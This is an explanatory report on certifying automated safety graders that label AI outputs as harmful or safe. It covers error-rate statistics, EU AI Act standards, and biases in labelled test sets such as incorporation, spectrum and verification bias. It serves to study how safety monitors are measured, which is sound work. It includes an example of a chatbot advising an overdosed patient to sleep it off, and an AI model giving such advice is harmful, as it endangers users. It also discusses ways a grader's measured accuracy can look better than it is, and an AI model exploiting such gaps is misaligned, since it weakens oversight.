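# Certifying Automated Safety Graders: Sample Sizes, Accuracy Thresholds and Transfer to Deployment

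## What a safety grader is and what certifying one means

An automated safety grader is software that labels an AI system's output, or a sequence of its actions, as harmful or safe. Some graders, which researchers call "LLM judges", are general-purpose language models with a written policy in their prompt. Others are classifiers trained specifically for this task. Certifying a grader means showing, on cases that people have labelled, that its labels are accurate enough for a stated purpose. The purpose matters because a grader that is accurate enough for one job can be useless for another.

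Suppose a user of a health chatbot writes that her 81-year-old father has taken twice his usual dose of heart medicine, and asks whether this can wait until morning. The chatbot replies that he should lie down, drink some water and see how he feels after a night's sleep. The grader, a language model instructed to flag any response that could cause physical harm, labels the reply "safe", perhaps because the reply contains no dangerous instruction or alarming words. A physician reading the same exchange labels it "harmful" because the advice delays a call to a poison centre. The physician's verdict is the reference label, which testers treat as the truth when they evaluate the grader. The grader has produced a false negative, since "positive" means harmful here.

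Graders are needed because physicians can't read every response. At an assumed two minutes a case, one reviewer would need 333 hours, more than eight working weeks, to read 10,000 responses, and would have to start again with the next version of the model. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) give cost, time and scale as the reasons evaluators use language models as judges, and their own simulated comparison uses 100 human labels and 10,000 from a judge. They also object to evaluators' usual "blind trust" in the judge, which means taking its verdicts as the truth without first measuring how often it is wrong.

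### Gate and instrument

People put graders to two quite different uses.

A grader used as a gate checks each response before the user sees it, or each action before an agent carries it out, and its verdict decides whether that response or action goes ahead. If it wrongly passes the chatbot's reply about the heart medicine, the daughter reads the reply and goes to bed, and correct verdicts on later cases don't undo the mistake. False alarms also do harm, because each one withholds a harmless answer from somebody who needed it.

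A grader can be used as an instrument to measure how often a system fails. An evaluator runs the system on a few thousand prompts, has the grader label the responses, and estimates the failure rate from the share flagged. Individual verdicts matter little here because the estimate depends on the total. A grader that makes mistakes can still be useful if the evaluator knows how often it errs in each direction and corrects the total accordingly.

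So a gate needs low error rates, while an instrument can have fairly high ones as long as the evaluator knows them and they stay constant. Keeping them constant is probably harder. If a developer trains the next version of the chatbot to sound warmer, the same grader may miss more of its bad advice, and the measured failure rate would then fall even though the true rate had not.

The same software can vet individual answers and choose between models at the same time. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes an open-source framework in which language models score each response for regulatory compliance as it appears, and the accumulated scores determine which model gets the next request. The four small models tested as judges matched the human annotations only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time. An error rate low enough for choosing between models over a month may be too high for vetting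 a single answer, so a certificate for such a grader has to specify which use it covers.

### The basic measures, from one table

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 responses at random from a system's real traffic, and experts label all of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Truly harmful | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| Grader passes | 1 | 945 | 946 |
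| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly harmful, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the grader flags, 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe cases that it passes, 945 of 990, or 95.5%. The remaining 4.5% is the false positive rate.

Predictive value answers the question a user of the grader actually has: given this verdict, how likely is it to be right? A "safe" verdict is right in 945 of 946 cases. A "harmful" verdict is right in 9 of 54, which is one in six. That looks odd next to a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity above 95%, but there are 99 safe cases for every harmful one, and a small percentage of a large group outnumbers a large percentage of a small group. With base rate $p$, sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, the predictive value of a flag is

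$$\frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}$$

If the same grader is used in a setting where 10% of cases are harmful, the share of its flags that are correct rises from 17% to about 69%, even though the grader hasn't changed. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore the natural quantities to certify, but nobody can calculate from them alone how likely a flag is to be correct.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide to how well a safety grader works. The grader in the table is right 954 times in 1,000, or 95.4%. A grader that never flags anything would score 99%, because it would get all 990 safe cases right and all 10 harmful cases wrong. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population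 that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. A safety grader that flags nothing can therefore meet a requirement of "95% accuracy" that doesn't mention sensitivity.

The table also shows the two uses coming apart. As a gate, this grader lets one harmful response in ten through and blocks 45 harmless ones to stop nine. Many operators would find that unacceptable. As an instrument it reports a failure rate of 5.4% where the truth is 1%, which is worse than it sounds for a developer whose limit is 2%. But the evaluator can repair the figure. The expected share of flags, $f$, depends on the true failure rate, $r$, in a simple way, which Feng and colleagues use to build their test:

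$$f = (1 - Sp) + (Se + Sp - 1)\, r$$

Subtracting the false positive rate of 4.545% from the 5.4% and dividing by 0.8545 gives 1%. The result is exact only because the error rates come from the same table. In practice, the evaluator estimates them on a smaller set of human-labelled cases, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the result.

The lower confidence bound expresses that uncertainty. Only ten of the thousand labelled cases measure sensitivity, the quantity that matters most for safety. The grader flagged nine of them, or 90%, but a grader with a true sensitivity of only 70% would also flag nine or more fairly often. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the sensitivity at which a result this good or better would have a probability of just 5%. For nine out of ten, it is 61%. For specificity, which rests on the other 990 cases, the bound is about 94%, close to the observed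 95.5%. An evaluator who used this method on many test sets would get a bound below the true value at least 95% of the time.

### Certification as a hypothesis test

To certify a grader, the evaluator first fixes the required accuracy, say a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The null hypothesis is that the grader falls short on at least one of the two. The evaluator certifies the grader only if results this good would have a 5% chance or less under that hypothesis. In practice, this means certifying the grader if both lower confidence bounds exceed the required values.

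The grader in the table fails certification. Its specificity of 94% meets the 90% threshold, but its sensitivity falls short. It flagged nine of ten harmful cases, which puts the lower bound on its sensitivity at 61%, below the required 80%. A grader with a true sensitivity of exactly 80% would flag nine or ten of ten harmful cases in 38% of such tests. It would flag all ten in 11% of them, so even a perfect score on ten harmful cases would not have been enough for certification.

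The decision can go wrong in two ways. False certification means passing a grader that falls short, and the rule caps its probability at 5%. Requiring both measures to pass does not raise the cap, because a grader that falls short on one measure must still pass the test for that measure. False rejection means refusing a grader that is good enough, and the rule does not cap its probability. That probability depends on how many cases the evaluator has and how far the grader exceeds the requirement. With ten harmful cases and a required sensitivity of 80%, the probability of false rejection is 100%.

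It seems reasonable to presume that a grader falls short of the requirement until the data show otherwise, at least when a missed case can hurt somebody. The reverse test would presume that the grader meets the requirement and refuse it only if the data showed otherwise. With ten harmful cases and a required sensitivity of 80%, the reverse test would refuse a grader only if it flagged five or fewer. A grader with a true sensitivity of 60% would then pass 63% of the time. It would pass more often with five harmful cases and could never fail with none, so developers would have a reason to collect little data. The ordinary test can be harsh on a developer whose good grader fails for lack of evidence, but that developer can label more cases.

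Feng and colleagues give certification the same form, but they certify the system under test. Their null hypothesis is that the system's failure rate is at or above a tolerated limit, and they cap the probability of wrongly certifying it. They require no accuracy of the grader beyond flagging harmful responses more often than safe ones, and they use its estimated error rates to set the threshold that the system must meet. A poor grader leaves the procedure valid but less able to certify sound systems. If the grader is poor enough, the evaluator does better to ignore it and rely on the human labels alone. This suggests that a fixed required accuracy is best suited to gates. For an instrument, it is essential to measure the error rates honestly, and a minimum accuracy mainly saves people from wasting effort on graders too weak to help.

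### Does any rule supply the required accuracy?

The test needs a threshold, and the obvious place to look for one is the law. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product or system meets stated requirements. The planned European standard on the subject gives its purpose as assurance to stakeholders, according to the scope reproduced in Genorma's *AI Conformity assessment framework*. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, most providers (those who develop a system and put it on the market) may carry out the assessment themselves. For certain systems, the assessment must be done by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Accreditation is the process by which a national accreditation body checks that the organisations which test and certify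 are competent to do so.

Standards are voluntary technical documents that explain how to meet a requirement. The European standards organisations write "harmonised" standards at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it has a presumption of conformity, and the authorities must prove otherwise, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. This reverses the burden of proof in the hypothesis test. If a harmonised standard contained a lax test for graders, a provider who passed it would initially be presumed to conform.

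Most of this system is not yet in operation. The Act's strictest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates credit (European Commission, *AI Act* overview). For standalone systems, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The regulation's second recital lists the late arrival of standards as one reason. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards organisations responsible, had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

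One duty that affects graders took effect earlier. Since 2 December 2026 the amended Act has prohibited, among other things, putting a system on the market without adequate safeguards if it can foreseeably produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Recital 12 of the European Union regulation lists content classification and filtering, that is, gates, among the possible safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, though the recital does not put a figure on "sufficiently".

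The Act also sets no specific accuracy level for high-risk systems. Article 15 demands an "appropriate level of accuracy", and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read this as deliberate, because EU product law states the required result and leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) in turn requests standards that make providers select, declare, measure and validate their own accuracy metrics and levels. It defines accuracy as the capability of a system to perform its task, which covers far more than the share of right answers. The requirement applies to the high-risk system, while a grader is usually only the tool that tests it. The nearest thing to a rule for graders is the demand that providers "reliably measure" accuracy. One could argue that a provider fails to do this if it uses a grader whose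 error rates are unknown.

The standards themselves are at the following stage:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for AI providers | Published in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy of AI systems | Project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | In development |
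| ISO/IEC 4213 | Measuring the performance of classifiers and other models | Draft, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating language-processing systems | Draft, September 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the quality management standard, which covers how a provider organises its work, as the first in support of the EU AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026. An accuracy threshold would more naturally belong in the accuracy standard, but the project page from DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework*, records only that work has begun. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a document for every sector, so a specific threshold is unlikely. Judging by its title, the draft in DIN's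 *ISO/IEC DIS 4213* (2026) covers how to measure a classifier's performance. A standard for graders could borrow from it but would still need to set the level of performance required.

According to the European Parliament timeline, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, by October 2026. It points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

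As of early December 2026, neither the AI Act nor the Commission's request to the standard writers sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity for a safety grader, and no published harmonised standard deals specifically with accuracy. Regulators of some medical tests, by contrast, do set such minimums. This finding covers the EU's rules for high-risk systems, and it remains open whether the Code of Practice, an accreditation body's rules or a standard from outside the EU contains a figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming accuracy standard to prescribe procedure and leave the hard choices to providers. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, from December 2027 for standalone ones, providers will have to list and justify their metrics in the technical documentation. A provider who relies on a grader will therefore probably have to choose the required accuracy and defend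 it there.

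## Building the labelled test set

A provider has to use labelled cases to show that a grader meets its chosen accuracy threshold. The labels can be wrong, and the cases can differ from the ones the grader will be used on. Labelling more cases fixes neither problem. The US Food and Drug Administration states in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that adding subjects to a biased study does not reduce the bias. The guidance concerns tests for disease, but its arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no test, including a grader.

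### Panels, votes and adjudication

No decisive test can show whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, so the reference label has to come from people who apply a written policy. Doctors have the same difficulty with some conditions, and they often convene a panel of experts. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023), a review, considers a panel adequate when the condition is only vaguely defined, but notes that few recommendations exist on how to run one. The experts may vote separately, discuss only the cases on which they differ, or discuss every case until they agree. Joint discussion gives strong personalities too much influence. Separate votes avoid this and also record how often the experts disagree, so it seems better to start with separate votes and then discuss only the cases where they split.

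If reviewers make unrelated mistakes and each is right 95% of the time, on harmful and safe cases alike, a majority of three is right 99.3% of the time. Adjudication gets the same result with less work. Two reviewers label every case, and a third decides only where they disagree, which happens in 95 cases per 1,000. In another two or three cases per 1,000, the first two reviewers agree on the wrong label, so the third does not check it.

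Reviewers' mistakes are usually correlated. If 3% of cases fool every reviewer, because the policy is ambiguous or the harm takes specialist knowledge to see, the majority will be wrong at least 3% of the time, however many people vote. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases from a trial in which government AI safety institutes tested AI agents and compared two judge models with human annotators. One example is whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. A vote would produce a label for this case, but someone needs to write a rule to resolve the ambiguity.

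The FDA recommends that a panel create its criteria independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen, and that the test's label describe those criteria. For a grader, this means finishing the policy before running the grader on the test cases. Otherwise the people writing the policy may unintentionally resolve its ambiguities the way the grader did. In the institutes' exercise, participants refined their safety definitions during annotation, which is sensible in research on methods but would weaken a certificate.

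A panel should also be able to reproduce its own verdicts. The systematic review *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* suggests checking this by giving the panel a sample of old cases again, without its earlier answers, and notes that this is easy but seldom done. The check seems worthwhile, because Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that annotators sometimes changed their judgment when they saw the same prompt again. Most languages in that exercise also had too few reviewers for much cross-checking.

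Some cases stay unclear however long a panel discusses them. If the panel must answer yes or no, its labels hide that doubt. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, argue that this can bias the accuracy estimate. Dropping the unclear cases is probably worse, since the grader is likely to struggle with them too. Seah and colleagues saw both practices. Some annotators forced a pass or fail while others readily chose "not applicable", and the discrepancy rates between judge and human excluded the "not applicable" cases.

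It is better to allow the label "unclear" and calculate the accuracy twice. The FDA suggests this for unclear test results, and it works equally well for unclear labels. Suppose the panel calls 100 outputs harmful and another 30 unclear, and the grader flags 85 of the harmful ones and 10 of the unclear ones. Its sensitivity is 85% if the unclear cases count as safe and 73% if they count as harmful. If the required sensitivity is 80%, then even before any allowance for chance, the grader passes or fails depending on how those 30 cases are counted, and readers of the certificate should know that.

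### Hiding the grader's verdict from the labellers

Reviewers who can see the grader's verdict will agree with it more often than they otherwise would. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) calls this incorporation bias, because the test under evaluation becomes part of the standard it is measured against. This raises both measured sensitivity and specificity. In one of the paper's examples, two cardiologists decided who had acute heart failure from patients' files, which included chest X-rays. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was then the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which shows only that the cardiologists gave it a lot of weight.

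Showing reviewers the grader's verdicts can inflate its measured accuracy. Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful. It misses 20 harmful outputs and raises 45 false alarms. If reviewers who would label everything correctly on their own see the verdicts and give way in one disagreement out of five, they label four of the missed cases "safe" and nine of the false alarms "harmful". All 13 mistakes make the grader look more accurate, and its measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 85% (89 of 105 cases labelled harmful).

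*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) analysed 184 medical studies covering 218 test evaluations, and compared studies of the same test with and without particular design flaws. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a sick patient divided by the odds of one in a healthy patient. The ratio was 1.3 times as high (confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9) when the people reading the reference test knew the result of the test being evaluated. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags harmful cases at odds of 4 to 1 and safe cases at odds of 1 to 9, so its ratio is 36. Multiplying that ratio by 1.3 would raise the grader's apparent sensitivity to 84% at the same specificity.

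So the average effect in medicine was modest and may have been close to zero. But judging harm probably leaves more room for persuasion than reading most laboratory tests, and a language model can supply a fluent argument along with its verdict. In the multilingual exercise by Vij and colleagues, the sample annotation sheets show the judge model's label and written rationale next to the column for the human label. Annotators also had to explain in writing any disagreement with the judge, so agreeing took less work, and the measured rate of disagreement is likely to be too low.

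The institutes noticed the problem. After feedback from the previous round, Seah and colleagues kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, although annotators could still consult them. The gaps between judges and humans were wider than in the previous round. Taking the verdicts off the sheet would have widened the gaps, but Seah and colleagues point out that the models, risks and languages also differed, so nobody can tell how much of the change it caused.

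Hiding the grader's verdicts from reviewers can leave errors in the labels, because the grader may have flagged something real that a reviewer missed, such as a single unauthorised payment in the middle of a long log of an agent's actions. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the protocol of a trial comparing two scans for the disease, describes the same trade-off. Showing the panel the scan exaggerates the scan's accuracy, but withholding it can lead the panel to the wrong diagnosis. As a compromise, a staged panel can record a verdict without the test result, then see the result and decide again. The trial's planners rejected this as too slow for their scale, but it is easier with a grader's test set because reviewers don't need a patient present. An evaluator could use the blind labels for the certificate and separately report how many labels changed, and in which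 direction, after reviewers saw the grader's verdicts.

### What label errors do to a good grader

Even careful, blinded reviewers make mistakes, and these can do surprising damage. Suppose 10% of cases are harmful and the reference labels have 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The grader is perfect: it flags every harmful output and nothing else. For 1,000 outputs, the comparison looks like this:

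| | Reviewers say harmful | Reviewers say safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader flags | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Perfect grader passes | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The grader caught every harmful output, but an evaluator who treats the reviewers' labels as the truth will conclude that it caught only 95 of 140, a sensitivity of 68%. The other 45 are safe outputs that the reviewers labelled harmful. There are so many of them because safe outputs outnumber harmful ones nine to one. Apparent specificity falls only slightly, to 99.4%.

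For a grader with true sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, a reference with sensitivity $Se_r$ and specificity $Sp_r$, and base rate $p$, the apparent sensitivity is

$$\frac{p\,Se_r\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp_r)(1-Sp)}{p\,Se_r + (1-p)(1-Sp_r)}$$

provided that the grader's errors and the reviewers' errors are unrelated. The base rate matters enormously. With the same reviewers, a perfect grader would appear 95% sensitive if half the cases were harmful, and only 16% sensitive if 1% were.

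Measured accuracy can also be too high if the grader's errors are related to the reviewers' errors. A second grader that makes exactly the reviewers' mistakes, perhaps because its developer trained it on their earlier labels, would miss five harmful outputs and wrongly flag 45 safe ones, yet appear perfect because it matches the reference every time. A provider comparing the two graders on measured accuracy would pick the worse one. Kohn and colleagues give the general rule that unrelated errors in the reference make a test look worse than it is, while shared errors make it look better. It therefore helps to know where a grader's training labels came from before trusting its measured accuracy.

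The most reliable remedy is better labels. If three reviewers with unrelated errors label every case and the majority decides, the perfect grader's apparent sensitivity rises from 68% to 94%. If all three mislabel the same 3% of cases, it reaches only about 78%. Nearly all the error comes from safe outputs that reviewers called harmful, so an evaluator could save effort by sending only the 140 cases labelled "harmful" to two more reviewers. With unrelated errors, the apparent sensitivity would then be about 96%, for 280 extra labels instead of 2,000. This rule selects cases by the human label alone, so it does not directly favour the grader. However, it leaves five truly harmful outputs labelled "safe", and if those are subtle cases that graders also miss, the estimate will be somewhat too high.

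Re-examining only the cases where grader and reviewers disagree can make the grader look more accurate than it is. Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against it. In the FDA's example, a new test agrees with an imperfect older one in 211 of 220 patients. Researchers apply an accurate third test to the nine disagreements, find that the new test was right in eight, and correct the table accordingly. Agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, and the new test appears to have detected 45 of 46 sick patients. It actually detected 44 of 51. Both tests were wrong about seven patients, and nobody re-examined them because the tests agreed.

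This procedure can only make the new test look better, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. Even using a coin toss as the third test would improve the figures. Adjudicating between two human reviewers avoids this bias, because neither of them is being tested. An evaluator who wants experts to check disagreements between the grader and the reviewers should also send them a random sample of the agreements, then weight the results to represent all the cases.

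When no reference is good enough, the FDA recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", though the calculations are the same. For a grader, positive percent agreement would be the share of outputs reviewers called harmful that the grader also flagged. The new terms avoid implying that the reviewers' labels are correct, since the grader and the reviewers can agree and both be wrong.

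Percent agreement also changes with the base rate. In the example of 220 patients, positive agreement between the two tests was 90.9%. With four times as many healthy patients and no change in either test, it would have been 76.8%. Overall agreement can also hide large differences in positive agreement. In another of the FDA's examples, two new tests each agree with the older one in 96.5% of patients, but their positive agreement is 67.8% and 97.6%. A certificate based on percent agreement therefore describes only one comparison at one base rate, which is weaker evidence than most buyers will assume.

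Latent class models attempt to do without a reference. At least three labellers, human or automated, judge every case. The analyst treats the truth as a hidden variable and finds the base rate and error rates that best explain how often each pattern of verdicts occurs, such as "all three flag" or "only the second flags". The method assumes that the labellers' errors are unrelated within the harmful cases and within the safe ones. With only three labellers, the data can't test this assumption. The eight possible patterns supply seven independent frequencies, and all seven are needed to estimate the base rate and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity.

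The assumption that judges err independently looks especially doubtful for AI judges. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports widespread dependence among 18 models, within and across six model families, and concludes that their consensus may reflect shared errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models as checkers of feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the sound feedback but flagged less than 25% of the faulty feedback, and taking a majority vote did not fix this. In an extreme case, 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and three judges all flag the same 25 of them and nothing else. The best-fitting explanation is then that only 2.5% of outputs are harmful and all three judges are perfect.

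The FDA notes that different latent class models can fit the same data equally well yet produce very different accuracy estimates, so it recommends reporting results under a range of assumptions. These models are therefore useful for showing how much a conclusion depends on the labels being right, but they seem too fragile to be the sole basis for certifying a safety grader. A vote among AI judges is also a poor substitute for human reference labels.

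### Random samples and added harmful cases

Accurate labels on unsuitable cases also mislead. An evaluator can draw cases in three ways, which Kohn and colleagues distinguish by what each allows one to calculate:

| Cases drawn | Labels directly show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At random from real traffic | Base rate, sensitivity, specificity, predictive values | Few harmful cases |
| Separately from harmful and safe cases | Sensitivity, specificity | Obvious cases may crowd out hard ones |
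| Separately from flagged and passed outputs | Predictive values | Sensitivity and specificity require weighting |

Random sampling is the easiest method to defend, because each kind of case appears in the test set about as often as in deployment. But if 1% of outputs are harmful, an evaluator who wants 100 harmful cases has to label about 10,000 outputs.

Adding known harmful cases, which medical researchers call enrichment, solves the shortage. Developers of medical AI use it too, for instance in a trial of a test for diabetic eye disease. But the evaluator then chooses the base rate in the test set, so predictive values calculated from that set don't apply to real use. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of a rare spinal infection that matched 63 patients with 126 controls. Five of the patients and one control had three classic symptoms together, and the researchers reported a positive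 predictive value of five in six, or 83%. This figure would be right only in a clinic where a third of patients with back pain had the infection. An evaluator who knows the base rate in real traffic can use the formula for predictive value to calculate the right figure. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains why predictive value cannot be calculated from cases and controls alone when the size of their source is unknown.

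The selection of harmful and safe cases is a less visible problem. Known harmful cases tend to be flagrant, since that is how they became known, while the safe cases developers add for balance tend to be bland. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) describes the medical counterpart as comparing "the sickest of the sick" with the healthiest of the healthy, and relates it to the validation of AI systems. The resulting error is called spectrum bias. A safety grader's test set built this way would lack harmful cases such as a calm, well-written reply that delays a call to a poison centre, and safe cases such as the poison centre's own leaflet, which is full of alarming words.

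Suppose a grader catches 98% of blatant harm and 60% of subtle harm. Its sensitivity would be 94% on a test set where 90% of the harmful outputs are blatant, but only 71% in real traffic where 30% of them are.

In medical research, Lijmer and colleagues found that the worst design fault they could measure was comparing patients already diagnosed with a separate control group. Studies that did this had a diagnostic odds ratio 3.0 times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population (confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For a grader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a threefold increase in the odds ratio would raise apparent sensitivity to 92% at the same specificity. The factor of 3.0 is an average over many medical tests and shouldn't be expected to hold for graders, but the bias is likely to be in the same direction.

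An evaluator can reduce this problem by searching for harmful cases in ways that don't depend on how obvious they are. High-risk topics, such as medication doses, are a good place to search because they contain both subtly harmful cases and safe ones that look similar. The FDA also recommends reporting results from the intended population separately from any others. A grader's certificate could therefore report sensitivity separately for a random sample of traffic and for the added cases. If the two sensitivities differ widely, the added cases were probably unrepresentative, though a random sample with ten harmful cases would reveal only a large difference.

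Enrichment can also reduce the effect of label errors on measured sensitivity. The perfect grader that appeared 68% sensitive at a base rate of 10% would appear 95% sensitive in a set where half the cases were truly harmful, provided the evaluator selects the extra cases without using the faulty labels. If the evaluator instead adds more outputs that the reviewers had already called harmful, about a third of them are really safe, as 45 of the 140 were before, and the perfect grader still appears 68% sensitive. The extra cases need to come from another source, such as the high-risk topics, and then go to the reviewers along with the rest.

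### Sampling by the grader's verdict

Running a grader costs less than human review, so an evaluator can run it on every output first and use its verdicts to choose which ones people read. The flagged outputs include most of the harmful ones, so reviewers will tend to start there. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them harmful, and the grader has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Reviewers label every flagged output and a random 5% of the others.

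| | Truly harmful | Truly safe | Total | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 400 | 190 | 590 | 590 |
| Grader passes | 100 | 9,310 | 9,410 | 470 |

The labelled outputs include the 400 harmful ones that the grader flagged and, on average, five that it missed. An evaluator who calculates sensitivity from these alone gets 400 out of 405, or 99%. Specificity appears to be only 71%, because the labelled set includes all 190 false alarms but only about 465 of the 9,310 correct passes. This distortion is called verification bias, and it arises whenever the test result influences which cases get the reference test and the analyst ignores that. In the extreme case, an audit labels only flagged outputs, finds no missed harm, and so gives every grader a sensitivity of 100%.

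Medical researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies from leading journals had this bias.

The standard correction comes from the researchers Colin Begg and Robert Greenes. It uses the labelled outputs to estimate what share of each group is harmful, then applies that share to the whole group. Let $n_f$ and $n_p$ be the numbers of flagged and passed outputs, and $h_f$ and $h_p$ the shares found harmful among the labelled ones in each group. Then

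$$\text{corrected sensitivity} = \frac{n_f h_f}{n_f h_f + n_p h_p}$$

Here $n_f h_f$ is 400 and $n_p h_p$ is 9,410 × 5/470, or 100. The corrected sensitivity is 400 out of 500, which is the true 80%. Each missed case that the reviewers found represents 20 in the full set. The same weighting restores the specificity to 98%.

The method assumes that, within the flagged group and within the passed group, harmful and safe outputs had the same chance of being labelled. Doctors can rarely guarantee this, because they also send patients for further tests for reasons other than the first test's result. An evaluator of a grader should guarantee it by drawing the outputs at random. Suppose the reviewers instead read 470 passed outputs that users had complained about, and found 50 of them harmful. The formula would then give an estimate of about 1,000 missed cases and a sensitivity of 29%. If the evaluator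 has recorded the complaints, they can apply the correction separately to outputs with and without one, much as *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes for clinical information about patients. That works only if reviewers also label some passed outputs without complaints. Newer corrections, including the resampling methods of Arifin and Yusof (2025) in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, also assume that the evaluator has recorded whatever influenced the selection.

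Even with the right formula, the corrected estimate of 80% in the example rests on only about five missed cases out of 1,060 labels. By chance, reviewers would find two or fewer about one time in eight, which would put the estimate at 91% or higher. They would find eight or more about equally often, which would put it at 71% or lower. If they find exactly five, the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 66%.

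Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how unstable corrected estimates of sensitivity can be. In their invented example, 500 people have a scan, and 75 of the 100 with abnormal results and 40 of the 400 with normal results then have a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity is 57% if five of those 40 have cancer, 77% if two do, 87% if one does and 100% if none do. They also examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%.

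In simulations, a screening study of 5,000 people that verified 10% of them was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100. Verifying a larger share helped only when it revealed more missed cases. An evaluator should therefore plan the labelling around the expected number of missed cases and state that number beside the sensitivity.

The same people should label the flagged and the passed outputs. If experts label the flagged ones and cheaper annotators label the rest, any subtle harm the annotators overlook will be counted as a correct pass instead of a miss by the grader. Lijmer and colleagues found that medical studies which used different reference tests for positive and negative results had a diagnostic odds ratio 2.2 times as high as those with a single reference test. Reviewers should also receive the flagged and passed outputs mixed together in random order. A reviewer who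 receives a batch of 590 flagged outputs knows the grader's verdict on every one, even if the annotation sheet doesn't show it.

Verdict-based sampling can still save a lot of human labelling for some purposes. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues used it to check language models that rate the relevance of search results. They grouped the results by the model's rating and sampled each group in proportion to its size. To estimate the average rating error to a fixed precision, they needed up to 76% fewer human labels than with simple random sampling, and about 85% fewer when they also used the model's confidence.

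But the saving reversed when Merlo and colleagues estimated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, on a collection where over 85% of results fell into one group. Evaluating one model then took 3,025 labels instead of 1,298. A safety evaluator is more likely to face that kind of imbalance, since the grader in the example passes 94% of outputs. Merlo and colleagues also measured overall error and agreement, and a sample that estimates those efficiently can be nearly useless for estimating sensitivity.

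Many graders produce a score as well as a verdict, and the evaluator can use the score to find more of the harmful outputs that the grader passed. Outputs that only just passed are more likely to be harmful than those with very low scores, so reviewers can read a larger share of them and give each one a smaller weight. Harmful outputs with very low scores remain hard to find. If reviewers read 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring passed outputs and 170 of the remaining 8,410, one harmful output among those 170 represents about 49 harmful outputs.

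## How many labelled cases are needed

In the first example, a grader had to show a sensitivity of 80%. Ten harmful cases were too few to show this even with a perfect score, but fourteen would have been enough if the grader had caught them all. Figures like these come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a series of independent trials. The sample size for sensitivity is the number of harmful cases, and the total number of labels can be a hundred times larger.

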